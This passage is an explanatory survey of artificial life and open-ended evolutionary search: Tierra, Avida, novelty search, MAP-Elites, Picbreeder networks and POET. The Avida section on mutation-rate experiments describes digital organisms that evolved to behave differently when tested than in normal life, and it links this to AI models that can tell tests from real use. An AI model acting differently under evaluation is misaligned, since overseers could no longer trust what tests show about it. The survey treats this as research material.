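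Deep learning has a larger role in recent work on radio-frequency chips. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University designs the metal structures that carry and combine high-frequency signals on a chip. Engineers usually start from a template and adjust its dimensions, but in work published in late 2024, the group allowed almost arbitrary patterns of metal. A grid of 25 by 25 squares, for example, each either metal or empty, has about 10^188 possible patterns, and a full electromagnetic simulation of each one is slow. The group trained a neural network on simulated examples to predict how a new pattern would behave, which reduced the design time to minutes.

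Deep learning here mainly replaces the simulator. Another method still has to propose the patterns, and a genetic algorithm can do that, as it did for the ST5 wires. The work covers radio components such as amplifiers and the structures around them, not the whole processors that headlines about chips designed by AI can suggest.

The layouts look almost random, and Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them. Engineers can still check a layout with a full simulation and then measure the finished chip. They have more reason to do so than the ST5 team had, because a search can exploit the network's errors, which are likely to be largest on patterns unlike its training data. Engineers can check digital logic more strictly. When Google's AlphaEvolve system proposed a change to an arithmetic circuit in one of the company's chips, engineers could verify that the new circuit computed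 the same function as the old one.

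## Digital organisms in Tierra and Avida

Lohn's antennas and Koza's circuits reproduced only if they scored well against a specification. Tierra, a virtual computer that Thomas Ray developed in 1990, ran programs that copied themselves. Ray set them no task, and a lineage lasted as long as it kept producing copies. Avida, a later system, also used self-copying programs but gave them extra processor time for solving logic problems, so the experimenters again chose some of the traits that were rewarded.

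### A world of memory and processor time

Ray treated processor time as energy and memory as space. He usually placed one handwritten program of 80 instructions in a block of memory that could hold 60,000, which he called the soup. This ancestor located its own beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, claimed a free block of that size, and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then received its own virtual processor and did the same. Ray had written the ancestor to debug the simulator, and it could only replicate.

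Its descendants filled most of the soup within about 400,000 executed instructions. A routine called the reaper then began removing programs, roughly the oldest first, though programs that caused errors moved up the queue. Variation came from random changes to bits in memory, copying mistakes, and instructions that occasionally gave a slightly wrong result.

Ordinary machine code would probably not have evolved under these conditions, because almost any random change breaks it. Holland had the same worry about Fortran. Ray therefore designed a language of only 32 instructions in which programs find code by its pattern instead of its address. For example, a jump followed by the pattern 0001 sends the processor to the nearest complementary pattern, 1110.

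Tierra had no explicit target, but the way it allocated processor time could still favour short programs. If Ray gave each program the same amount of time per turn, short programs had an advantage because they finished copying sooner. He could also make selection neutral to length by giving each program time in proportion to its length. Much of the ecology he described comes from runs that favoured short programs.

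### Parasites and what followed

Tierra stopped programs from overwriting each other, but any program could read and run its neighbours' code. In the ancestor program, the pattern 1100 marked the start of the copying routine and 1110 marked the end of the program. Changing one bit in instruction 42 turned 1100 into 1110. A program with this mutation measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine.

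When one of these offspring called the missing routine, the system searched outward for the matching pattern. If a complete program lay within a few hundred instructions, the offspring's processor ran that neighbour's routine to copy the offspring. The short program was a parasite, though it harmed its host only by competing for memory and processor time. It had little more than half as much code to copy as its host, a large advantage as long as hosts were nearby. When hosts became scarce, the parasites' calls failed, the errors moved the parasites up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered.

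Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes a series of further types, which arose over about a billion instructions:

| Length | Type |
|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor |
| 45 | Parasite that ran its neighbours' copying routine |
| 79 | Host that resisted the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | Parasite that could persist alongside the resistant host |
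| 80 | Hyper-parasite, which differed from the ancestor in 19 instructions |
| 61 | Social program that could replicate only beside similar programs |
| 27 | Cheater that lived between social programs |

The hyper-parasite took over the parasites' processors. When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine then jumped to the hyper-parasite's code instead of returning control to the parasite. That code stored the hyper-parasite's location and length in the parasite's processor, which from then on made copies of the hyper-parasite.

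Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, which left a soup full of close relatives. Social programs evolved next, and they saved space by using shorter patterns and relying on a neighbour to pass the processor back to them. A 27-instruction cheater located between two of these programs could capture the processor as it passed between them.

Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, according to a paper he wrote with Lehman and others. Instead, complex ecologies appeared the first time the program ran without crashing.

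These results support Ray's argument that organisms in such a system can create their own fitness functions. The 45-instruction program would have scored zero on any test of copying itself alone, yet it did very well beside the ancestor and badly beside the 79-instruction host. But the parasites could exist only because Ray's rules let programs run each other's code. He didn't design any particular relationship between organisms, but he recognised that the operating system and the instruction set would determine which ones could evolve.

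Parasites also helped more kinds of host survive. Ray turned mutation off and started a soup with hosts of 20 different lengths. After 30 million instructions, eight lengths remained. When he repeated the experiment with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's.

### Avida's rewards for logic

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993 at the California Institute of Technology. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* describes their main addition as extra processor time for completing computational tasks, such as adding two numbers. A program that solved a task ran faster and so replicated sooner.

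Darwin argued that an organ such as the eye must have developed through simpler stages that were useful in themselves. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Adami, Ofria, the microbiologist Richard Lenski and the philosopher Robert Pennock used Avida to test a version of that idea with nine logic functions. To perform a function, a digital organism must take one or two 32-bit strings and output exactly the right string.

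The hardest function, EQU, returns a 1 wherever two strings have the same bit and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language had only one logic instruction, NAND, which returns 0 if both its inputs are 1 and returns 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five NAND operations, along with instructions that move data. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

If a function needed at least n NAND operations, performing it multiplied a program's processor time by 2^n:

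| Functions | NAND operations needed | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

A program could earn each reward only once in its life, but the rewards multiplied together. A program that performed all nine functions would run about 34 million (2^25) times as fast as an equally long program that performed none.

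Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could replicate but could not perform any of the functions. The researchers ran populations for around 16,000 generations and varied which functions earned rewards:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

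The populations in the last row could earn the same large reward for EQU and tested more genotypes, about 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. But selection did not favor programs that could perform only half of EQU. Hinton and Nowlan's million combinations of on-off settings posed the same difficulty. The middle row shows that no one simpler function was essential, because EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 reward schemes that left out one or two of them.

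Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. That is a fair answer if the question is whether mutation and selection can build a complex function from simpler ones. But we can't learn from the experiment how often a similar series of rewards occurs in nature, because the researchers chose the functions and their rewards.

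### Steps that first lowered fitness

Because Avida records every ancestor, Lenski and colleagues could follow one successful lineage from its first program to its last. EQU appeared at the 111th step, where a step means a birth in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3 percent, but two cut it by more than half.

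One of these two mutations destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, and only two individuals ever carried the resulting genome. The next mutation in the lineage produced EQU. To test whether the harmful mutation had contributed to EQU or only happened to precede it, the researchers reversed it in the first program that could perform EQU. The program lost the function, so the harmful mutation had been necessary in that genome.

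Lehman and colleagues later imply that both severe mutations helped EQU evolve. In the original paper, only one did. The other disrupted replication, and the next mutation repaired the damage. Across all 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful in five cases and necessary for the function in three.

The final mutation in the lineage above was small, but EQU depended on many instructions. The first program to perform it had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the function. Of these 35, 22 also supported simpler functions. In another population, testing instructions one at a time identified only 17 as necessary for EQU, two fewer than in the human-written version. The test missed some of the instructions the program used because the genome contained backups, so the lower count does not show that evolution found a shorter program.

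Harmful steps seem most likely to matter when a population can keep a poor variant alive briefly. A search that kept only its best candidate would have discarded the program that lost NAND before it could produce EQU. Competition for limited resources may also help. Discover (2005) reports that when Ofria repeated the experiment with a limited supply of numbers for the programs to process, every population evolved EQU, in about a fifth of the time. He suspected this was because several specialised types now coexisted, which gave evolution more starting points.

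### The organisms that stopped replicating during the test

Ofria also used Avida to study how organisms evolve under high mutation rates. Organisms could benefit from performing tasks, which made them replicate faster, or from having genomes that tolerated mutations. To isolate the effect of mutation tolerance, he tried to block any mutation that increased the replication rate.

Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and returned the others to the population. Lehman and colleagues, including Ofria, report that replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise.

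Ofria eventually realised that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, while inputs in the main environment varied. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test inputs. They looked harmless in the test, returned to the population, and replicated quickly there.

Suppose one mutation speeds up replication everywhere, and another speeds it up except when the organism receives the numbers used in the test. The system deletes the first mutant and keeps the second, which then leaves more descendants than its slower neighbours. Because Ofria's system deleted only the mutants that were fast in the test, it selected for organisms that behaved differently in the test than outside it, and the organisms did not need to understand that they were being tested.

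He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment, so organisms could no longer use them to tell the two environments apart. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time, depending on the random inputs. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test by not performing it there. If it passed, it could perform the task later and replicate faster.

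A single test is weak protection against behaviour of this kind. If an organism performs a task with probability p in each independent test, its chance of never performing it in n tests is

$$(1-p)^n$$

An organism that performs the task half the time has a 50 percent chance of getting through one test and about a 0.1 percent chance of getting through ten. But one that performs it a tenth of the time would still get through ten tests about 35 percent of the time. More tests would therefore have favoured organisms that performed the task less often, and some of the unwanted adaptation could have continued.

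Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage during normal life and removing any organism as soon as it would have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms could no longer avoid removal by slowing down in a separate test environment. This was practical because he could watch every organism, and a fast replicator did no lasting damage before its removal. The same fix is harder to apply to AI models that can distinguish a test from real use, if even one failure in use would cause serious harm.

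The published account gives no figures for how often these behaviours evolved or how much replication rates rose. It is a first-hand report of a problem that arose during another experiment. Discover magazine described the same attempt to remove beneficial mutations in 2005, so the story is not a recent recollection.

### The organism that counted its steps

In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) used Avida to study how memory evolves. Their organisms followed a trail of food with marked turns. An organism could detect what was in its current cell but not in the next one, so stepping off the trail seemed to be the only way to find its end.

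Each new trail cell doubled an organism's bonus, and each step off the trail cancelled one of those doublings. Overshooting by one cell therefore halved the final bonus. The researchers thought organisms could do no better than this, and it was the usual strategy in other populations. But one of 50 populations evolved an organism that earned the full bonus on some trails.

Lehman and colleagues describe this organism as having evolved a step counter that let it stop exactly at the end of the trail. According to the original paper, it counted its steps only on trails that turned right. On trails that turned left, the same code counted its rotations, and the organism still overshot the end by one cell.

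On a right-turn trail, the code added one to a counter at each step and compared the total with 128, a number it got by reading the position of one of its own instructions in the genome. An earlier mutation had moved that instruction to position 128 by inserting another instruction before the loop. The counter began at 1, so the organism left the loop after 127 steps, then turned back along the trail and finished replicating.

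The number worked because of an accident in the experiment's design. Organisms met only four trails during evolution. Two of these trails turned right, and both had 127 steps after the third turn. When Grabowski and colleagues extended the end of a right-turn trail, the organism turned back too early. On an unfamiliar right-turn trail, it appeared to succeed but never finished replicating. On an unfamiliar left-turn trail, it turned the wrong way at the first corner.

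Varying the length of the trails at random, as Jakobi's approach to simulation suggests, would have ensured that no fixed number worked. The counter was still complex. It took thousands of generations to evolve, and one set of three mutations that contributed to it initially lowered fitness by about 3 percent. But it is better evidence that evolution can build a complicated mechanism than that it can produce a general ability to measure distance.

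### Are these worlds open-ended?

Ray considered a system alive if it could replicate itself and was capable of open-ended evolution, and he claimed that Tierra met both criteria. He argued that because instruction sets like Tierra's can express any computation, evolving machine code should be able to reach any level of complexity. But even if a language can express complex programs, selection may never produce them.

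There are reasons for doubt in Ray's own long runs. When he favoured short programs, genomes shrank to a limit of 22 instructions in one run, and 27 or 30 in others, and stayed there however long he continued. The 22-instruction program replicated in 146 processor cycles, compared with the ancestor's 839, which made it 5.75 times as fast. But there is a limit to how fast a program that only copies itself can become.

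When Ray gave no advantage to any length, programs stayed near the ancestor's size for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. They then quickly grew to between 400 and 800 instructions long, and Ray did not see them move to a substantially different range. In one run that favoured large programs, genomes grew past 23,000 instructions with no apparent limit. Because that run rewarded length directly, length alone is poor evidence of complexity.

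Some valuable changes came late. At the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, one program copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one, so it spent less time checking whether it had finished. Human programmers use the same technique, called loop unrolling. The change made copying faster, but it didn't give other organisms anything new to do, whereas the first parasites had.

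Avida has a clearer limit because it rewards a fixed set of functions. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced, the organisms could perform all nine by step 306. After that, they could become more efficient, but the environment rewarded no other functions. A researcher can add harder tasks, but those challenges come from the researcher, not from evolution.

### Measuring continued novelty

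Counting new types can't show whether evolution has levelled off. One Tierra run produced 366 different program lengths in 526 million instructions, and another produced 1,180 in 2.56 billion. New types were still appearing at a good rate, but mutation would produce some of them even if none had any advantage.

In the early 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed a way to separate useful novelty from this background. Their method gives each component of a system, such as a gene or a genotype, a counter that rises for as long as the component persists. In its simplest form, the activity of component i by time t is

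$$a_i(t) = \sum_{\tau \le t} \Delta_i(\tau)$$

where Δ_i(τ) is 1 if the component is present at time τ and 0 if it is not. Researchers then run a "shadow" version of the system with the same rates of birth, death and mutation, but choose at random which individuals reproduce. Components that last much longer in the real system than in the shadow are probably there because selection keeps them. If such components keep arriving and total activity keeps growing, the system counts as having unbounded evolutionary activity.

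Bedau, Packard and colleagues later applied these measures to two artificial systems, one of them similar to Tierra, and to the fossil record. Only the fossil record showed unbounded activity. This fits the levelling off in Ray's runs, but the result depends on what the researcher counts as a component, and fossil families and program genotypes are very different units. The measures also reflect whether a component persisted, not whether it was complex or interesting, so an endless supply of slightly better copying loops might score well.

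### Using AI models to search for new worlds

Recent projects use AI models to find artificial worlds or to write the organisms in them. Automated Search for Artificial Life (ASAL), which researchers at Sakana AI, MIT and elsewhere released in December 2024, applies a model trained on images and text to pictures of a simulation. One version of the search looks for rules that keep producing pictures the model rates as different from earlier ones in the run. This could find worlds that no person would have thought to try. But it moves the fitness function from the organisms to their world, and a simulation could score well without any richer evolution if its pictures change in ways the model rates as new.

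Digital Red Queen, from some of the same researchers in January 2026, uses a language model to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a virtual computer's memory. In 1991 Ray wrote that Core War programs could replicate but were unlikely to evolve, because random changes to their code nearly always broke them. A language model can propose changes that are far more likely to work. In each round, the system evolves a new program to beat all the earlier winners. The winners became better at fighting human-written programs they had not faced during evolution, but separate runs also converged on similar behaviour.

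## Novelty search and MAP-Elites, which reward difference

Tierra's programs had no target, but they still had to out-reproduce their neighbours. Kenneth Stanley, then a computer scientist at the University of Central Florida, found another way to search without a target through Picbreeder, a website he built with his students. A visitor saw 15 similar pictures, chose one or more as parents, and got a new set of variations. Visitors could publish the pictures they liked, and anyone could breed from those. A small neural network generated each picture by turning the position of each pixel into a colour. NEAT, the algorithm that Krcah adapted for his jumpers, mutated these networks and let them grow.

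### From an alien face to a car

Quanta Magazine (2019) dates Stanley's own discovery on the site to 2007. He started from an alien face that another user had bred, hoping for more alien faces. Stanley explains in slides from a 2014 workshop that the alien's eyes moved down the picture and became the wheels of a car. If he had wanted a car, he would not have picked the alien, because it didn't look like one. He adds that he would never have bred the alien himself either.

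Most of the site's best pictures had a similar history. Stanley concluded that scoring candidates by their closeness to a goal can block the intermediate forms that lead to it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such an objective deceptive and compare it to a Chinese finger trap. You have to push your fingers together before you can free them, because pulling them apart, the obvious approach, tightens the trap.

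Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested the idea on Picbreeder's own pictures. They ran the site's algorithm without people and scored each candidate by its resemblance to a picture that users had already bred. The population was 150 instead of 15, and each run could last 30,000 generations:

| Target picture | Generations it took on Picbreeder | Runs that matched it, out of 20 |
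|---|---|---|
| Simple shape | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

Even the successful copies had bulkier networks. The crescents contained about 20 functions on average, while the original had 7.

This comparison is uneven. Picbreeder's users only had to find something they liked, but the automated search had to reproduce one particular picture, which the researchers chose afterwards. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. The failures therefore partly reflect how rare any single picture is. The eye's history is better evidence for Stanley's idea. For about seven generations, the pictures leading to it looked nothing like an eye, so a search using a more accurate measure of resemblance would have been even more likely to discard them.

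### Rewarding what is new

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving unlike earlier ones. The experimenter first chooses a behaviour description, one or more numbers that summarise what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, they used the point where it finished. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours on record:

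$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here μ_i is the i-th nearest neighbour. The experimenter picks k and decides how to measure distance. The record contains the current population and an archive of past candidates whose novelty passed a threshold when they first appeared. Without the archive, a population could drift back to places it had left and be scored as novel there again. The candidates with the highest novelty then reproduce as usual. The program checks each candidate against the goal only to determine when to stop.

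Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and the goal is at (0, 4). A corridor runs straight towards the goal but ends at a wall just beyond (0, 3). The only open route goes east to (3, 0), north to (3, 4) and then back west. Earlier robots have finished at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). With k = 2 and squared distances, which Lehman and Stanley used in their mazes, two new robots would score as follows:

| Finishing point | Distance to goal | Two nearest earlier finishes | Novelty |
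|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3), in the dead end | 1 | (0, 2) and (0, 1) | (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 |
| (3, 0), on the open route | 5 | (0, 0) and (0, 1) | (9 + 10) / 2 = 9.5 |

A search that rewards closeness to the goal would rank the robot in the dead end above the one on the open route, which would rank below even a robot that never moved and so is only 4 units from the goal. Novelty search ranks the robot on the open route higher. Once both finishes are recorded, another robot that stops at (0, 3) has a novelty of only 0.5, while one that gets as far as (3, 3) scores 9. Under the closeness score, a robot on the open route would have to get within one unit of the goal to outscore the robot in the dead end.

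### Two mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley compared the two scores using the same NEAT settings, with up to 250,000 tests per run on the enclosed mazes. As a control, they also ran NEAT with random scores:

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved it | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

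On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 tests on average, about a third of the 56,334 needed when parents were chosen by the closeness score. On the hard maze, choosing parents by the closeness score worked no better than choosing them at random.

Their second task was walking. The simulated robot had two legs and no torso, and its neural network's only inputs showed whether each foot was touching the ground. The distance-based search rewarded how far the robot travelled in 15 simulated seconds. Novelty search recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass every second and rewarded paths unlike those already found. Over 50 runs of each, the best robots walked an average of 4.04 metres with novelty search and 2.88 metres with the distance score. The longest walks were 13.7 and 6.8 metres, respectively.

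More than 40 percent of the runs that rewarded distance ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps. Rewarding distance can favour whichever robot falls the furthest, as Sims found with his tall creatures, and falling further doesn't necessarily lead to walking. Novelty search also rewards falling at first, but once robots have fallen in a few different ways, they have to stay up longer to do something new. However, its results varied much more from run to run, so a single novelty search run could well do worse than one that rewarded distance.

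### Choosing what counts as different

Lehman and Stanley tested whether novelty search still works when there are many more possible behaviours to explore. They described each robot's route through the hard maze with 200 positions instead of one, which gave 400 numbers per robot, and novelty search did about as well as before. They suggest that this is because NEAT starts with small networks, which can produce only simple behaviour, so the search doesn't get stuck exploring chaotic routes early on.

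But the open maze shows that an unlimited space can be a serious problem. With two outer walls gone, a robot could score well without learning anything about getting round walls, just by wandering into empty space in a slightly different direction from the others.

The choice of description also matters. When Lehman and Stanley described behaviour only by how close a robot finished to the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. This description treats two robots on opposite sides of the goal as identical if they are equally far from it, so a robot on the open route may not count as novel. The original version's success therefore depended on a person choosing to compare robots by where they finished. That choice is a substantial hint in an enclosed maze, where solving the task means finishing in a particular place and the possible finishing places are limited. Lehman and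 Stanley expect more difficulty with tasks such as classifying patterns, where neither walls nor physics limit how behaviours can differ.

Novelty search also doesn't reward improving a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment with another algorithm, rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, but rewarding closeness to the goal as well gave more exact ones. Sometimes rewarding progress toward the goal works better than novelty search. In a student project, *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, goal-directed NEAT beat novelty search by a wide margin in every experiment. A course project is weak evidence, but it suggests that the earlier walking result may not carry over to other robots and settings. Lehman and Stanley had warned against concluding that novelty search is better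 in general.

### MAP-Elites, cell by cell

Lehman and colleagues define creativity as producing something both original and effective. Novelty search rewards only originality, while quality diversity algorithms reward both by looking for many different solutions, each as good as possible of its kind. The best known of these algorithms is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015).

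The experimenter chooses a performance score and a few features, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. This produces a grid in which each cell stands for one kind of candidate and holds the best example found so far, the elite. After a few random candidates have gone into the grid, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of its elite.
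2. Test the copy, and record its features and its performance.
3. Find the cell that matches its features.
4. If that cell is empty or its elite performed worse, put the copy there. Otherwise discard it.

For Krcah's jumpers, one feature might be the body's height at rest. A short creature would compete only with other short creatures, so a tower with a far higher score could not displace it. If a mutation halved a tower's height, the mutated offspring would go to a different cell and might survive there despite its lower score. Its own offspring could then do well in a third cell. A lineage can therefore change direction, much as Stanley did when his alien began to look like a car.

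The grid would not have corrected Krcah's original scoring rule, so motionless towers would still have won the cells for tall bodies. But the real jumpers would probably have survived in the cells for short ones, and anyone comparing the cells would have seen where the score was flawed.

MAP-Elites can use a lot of computing time because every cell needs its own good solution. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) try to reduce this time by using what elites have in common. They argue that solutions are worth combining even when they behave very differently, because their genotypes can still be similar. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs, borrows ideas from MAP-Elites. POET, which generates its own tasks, also lets solutions switch from one goal to another.

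### A map of gaits for a damaged robot

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in *Nature* in 2015), Antoine Cully, Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Mouret used such a map to help a six-legged robot recover from damage. The features were the fractions of time that each foot spent on the ground, and the performance score was walking speed. MAP-Elites filled the map in simulation, before any damage occurred, so the robot started with thousands of different gaits and a predicted speed for each.

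After damage, such as the loss of a leg, the robot tries the most promising gait, measures how well it works, and updates the predictions for that gait and similar ones. It stops when a tested gait's performance exceeds 90 percent of the highest performance predicted for the remaining gaits.

Suppose the map predicts speeds of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22 metres per second for three unrelated gaits. The robot tries the first and reaches only 0.05, because that gait relied on the missing leg. It then tries the second and reaches 0.23. The best prediction is now 0.23, and 90 percent of that is about 0.21, so the robot stops searching. If the second gait had reached only 0.15, the robot would have tried the third.

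Cully and his colleagues report that the robot took less than two minutes to find a gait that worked. A robotic arm using the same method usually took less than 30 seconds and fewer than 10 trials. These times do not include the much longer simulation that produced the map. The method works without diagnosing the damage or simulating it. Some gaits in the map happen to use the damaged leg very little, and tests on the real robot identify them. Choosing a gait by its measured speed also gives some protection against the reality gap.

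Nobody had set out to evolve a robot that avoided using its feet, but the map had a cell for every combination of foot contacts, including one for gaits in which all six feet spent no time on the ground. The researchers assumed this cell was impossible to fill, but MAP-Elites found a gait for it. Lehman and colleagues report that when the team watched the simulation, they saw that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows.

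The same collection describes an experiment in which researchers used MAP-Elites to find many ways for a simulated arm to move a small box. They disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box. Instead, some controllers struck the box with the gripper at an angle that forced the fingers apart and wedged the box between them. The arm could then carry the box to many positions.

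By this report's definition, neither result is clearly an exploit. The elbow gait moved the robot without using its feet, and its makers were pleased with it. The gripper is harder to judge. Forcing it open is a clever way round a jammed joint if the hardware can withstand the force, but an engineer who had locked the gripper for safety would reject this. Simulated contact forces are also easy to get wrong, so the trick might not work on a real arm.

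### When the measure of difference is wrong

A diversity score is also a specification, because someone has to define what counts as different. The robots that wandered outside the open maze exploited that definition. Each one finished somewhere new, but the experimenters wanted new ways of getting through the maze.

MAP-Elites can go wrong through either its features or its performance score, since both are specifications. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) lists images that fool neural networks among the things MAP-Elites has produced. If each cell stands for a kind of object and the score is an image classifier's confidence, the algorithm can fill the map with varied exploits, patterns that the classifier labels with high confidence but people can't recognise.

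A recent version of Picbreeder had a similar problem with pictures. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replaced the site's users with AI models that can interpret images. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions. They measured the variety of subjects by having another model write a one-sentence caption for every picture, then calculating how widely the captions' meanings were spread. The original human collection scored 0.730, and the highest-scoring AI version, which drew on 1,000 different personality descriptions for the models, scored 0.734.

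The machine runs scored slightly higher, but between 10 and 20 percent of their pictures were busy, mostly grey patterns that nobody could interpret. Earle and colleagues compare these to adversarial attacks, inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. The captioning model presumably described similar-looking noise in many different ways, which raised the score. The human collection was still more visually varied, and the researchers found it more evocative.

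The researchers calculated the caption score afterwards, and it did not affect which pictures reproduced, so strictly speaking the search did not exploit it. The patterns spread because of the models' own preferences. But a search that selected pictures by this score would have favored the patterns directly.

### Inside Picbreeder's networks

If the route to a picture affects the network that draws it, two networks could produce the same picture in very different ways. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw Picbreeder's skull, one evolved and one trained by gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. They rearranged the evolved network into regular layers without changing what it computed, then gave a network with the same layout random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull pixel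 by pixel.

The two skulls look identical. Because the networks take only a pixel's position as input, the researchers could draw each internal neuron's output as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the internal images are a patchwork with no clear symmetry until the final output.

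The researchers next changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, some weights opened the skull's mouth or made it wink while the rest of the face stayed intact. In the copy, changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the copy "fractured" because it handles one regularity in several disconnected places, and "entangled" because features that should be independent affect each other. They suggest that large AI models may have the same fault, which could limit their ability to generalise and to keep learning. They have much less evidence for this than for their claims about the pictures. It includes the older model GPT-3 adding pencils and pens correctly but failing with chickens and ducks.

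One plausible explanation is that people tend to continue a lineage when its mutants are interesting. Over many generations this would favour networks in which a small change has a coherent effect, even though no user was selecting for tidy networks. But the experiment does not show that the absence of a goal was the cause, because Picbreeder's networks also started small, changed their wiring as they grew, and had human judges. The paper does not claim that Picbreeder is a better way to train networks, and it predicts that evolution towards a fixed goal would produce similar disorder.

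The trained skull also weakens the idea that Woolley and Stanley's searches failed simply because their target was fixed. Gradient descent reached the same target, although it needed the layered version of the network. Scoring images by their closeness to the target was therefore an adequate guide for gradient descent, even though it didn't work for the evolutionary search.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that the wiring matters a good deal. When they kept the special wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised its other weights and trained it by gradient descent, some of the internal symmetry came back. They also got partly organised networks by repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others, but only at particular depths. To measure organisation, they changed each weight in turn and asked an AI model whether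 it could still recognise the picture:

| Share of weights that passed | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network from gradient descent | 18% | 28% | 24% |
| Picbreeder original | 63% | 86% | 57% |

The gap is large, but a weight that has no effect on the picture would also pass the test, so the score partly measures how well a network tolerates damage.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training score instead. A second network tries to compress the first network's internal activity, and the score rewards activity that is easy to compress as well as drawing the right picture. The resulting butterfly networks were visibly more regular inside. On a separate task, division in modular arithmetic, the fastest version of the method reached 99 percent accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual training steps. Lehman and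 Stanley worked on both this paper and the 2025 one, which hinted that tidy networks might require an open-ended search. The new result suggests that a fixed goal with a well-chosen extra term may be enough.

There is also some evidence that the internal difference has practical effects. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) trained the skull networks to open and close the mouth over 30 cycles, using only the pixels in that part of the picture. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while in ordinary trained networks it gradually degraded. This test somewhat favoured the evolved network, because the target pictures were made by changing one of its own weights. But it also did better when an image-editing model drew the targets, an open mouth and a smaller nose. When the researchers instead trained the networks to add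 an arbitrary X to one side of the skull, the evolved network lost much of the original picture too.

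## POET and other systems that invent their own tasks

MAP-Elites searches for many solutions to one fixed task. A search with a fixed task eventually stops making progress, because the population either solves the task and has little left to gain, as in Avida, or gets stuck on a local optimum. Lehman, Clune, Stanley and others at Uber AI Labs developed POET to avoid both problems by evolving obstacle courses together with the simulated walkers that cross them.

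### One cycle of POET

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) starts each run with flat ground and an untrained neural network. The network controls a two-legged walker that senses the ground ahead with ten rangefinders. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or using a lot of force, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. POET describes each course with a short list of numbers, including the ranges of stump heights and gap widths and the roughness of the ground.

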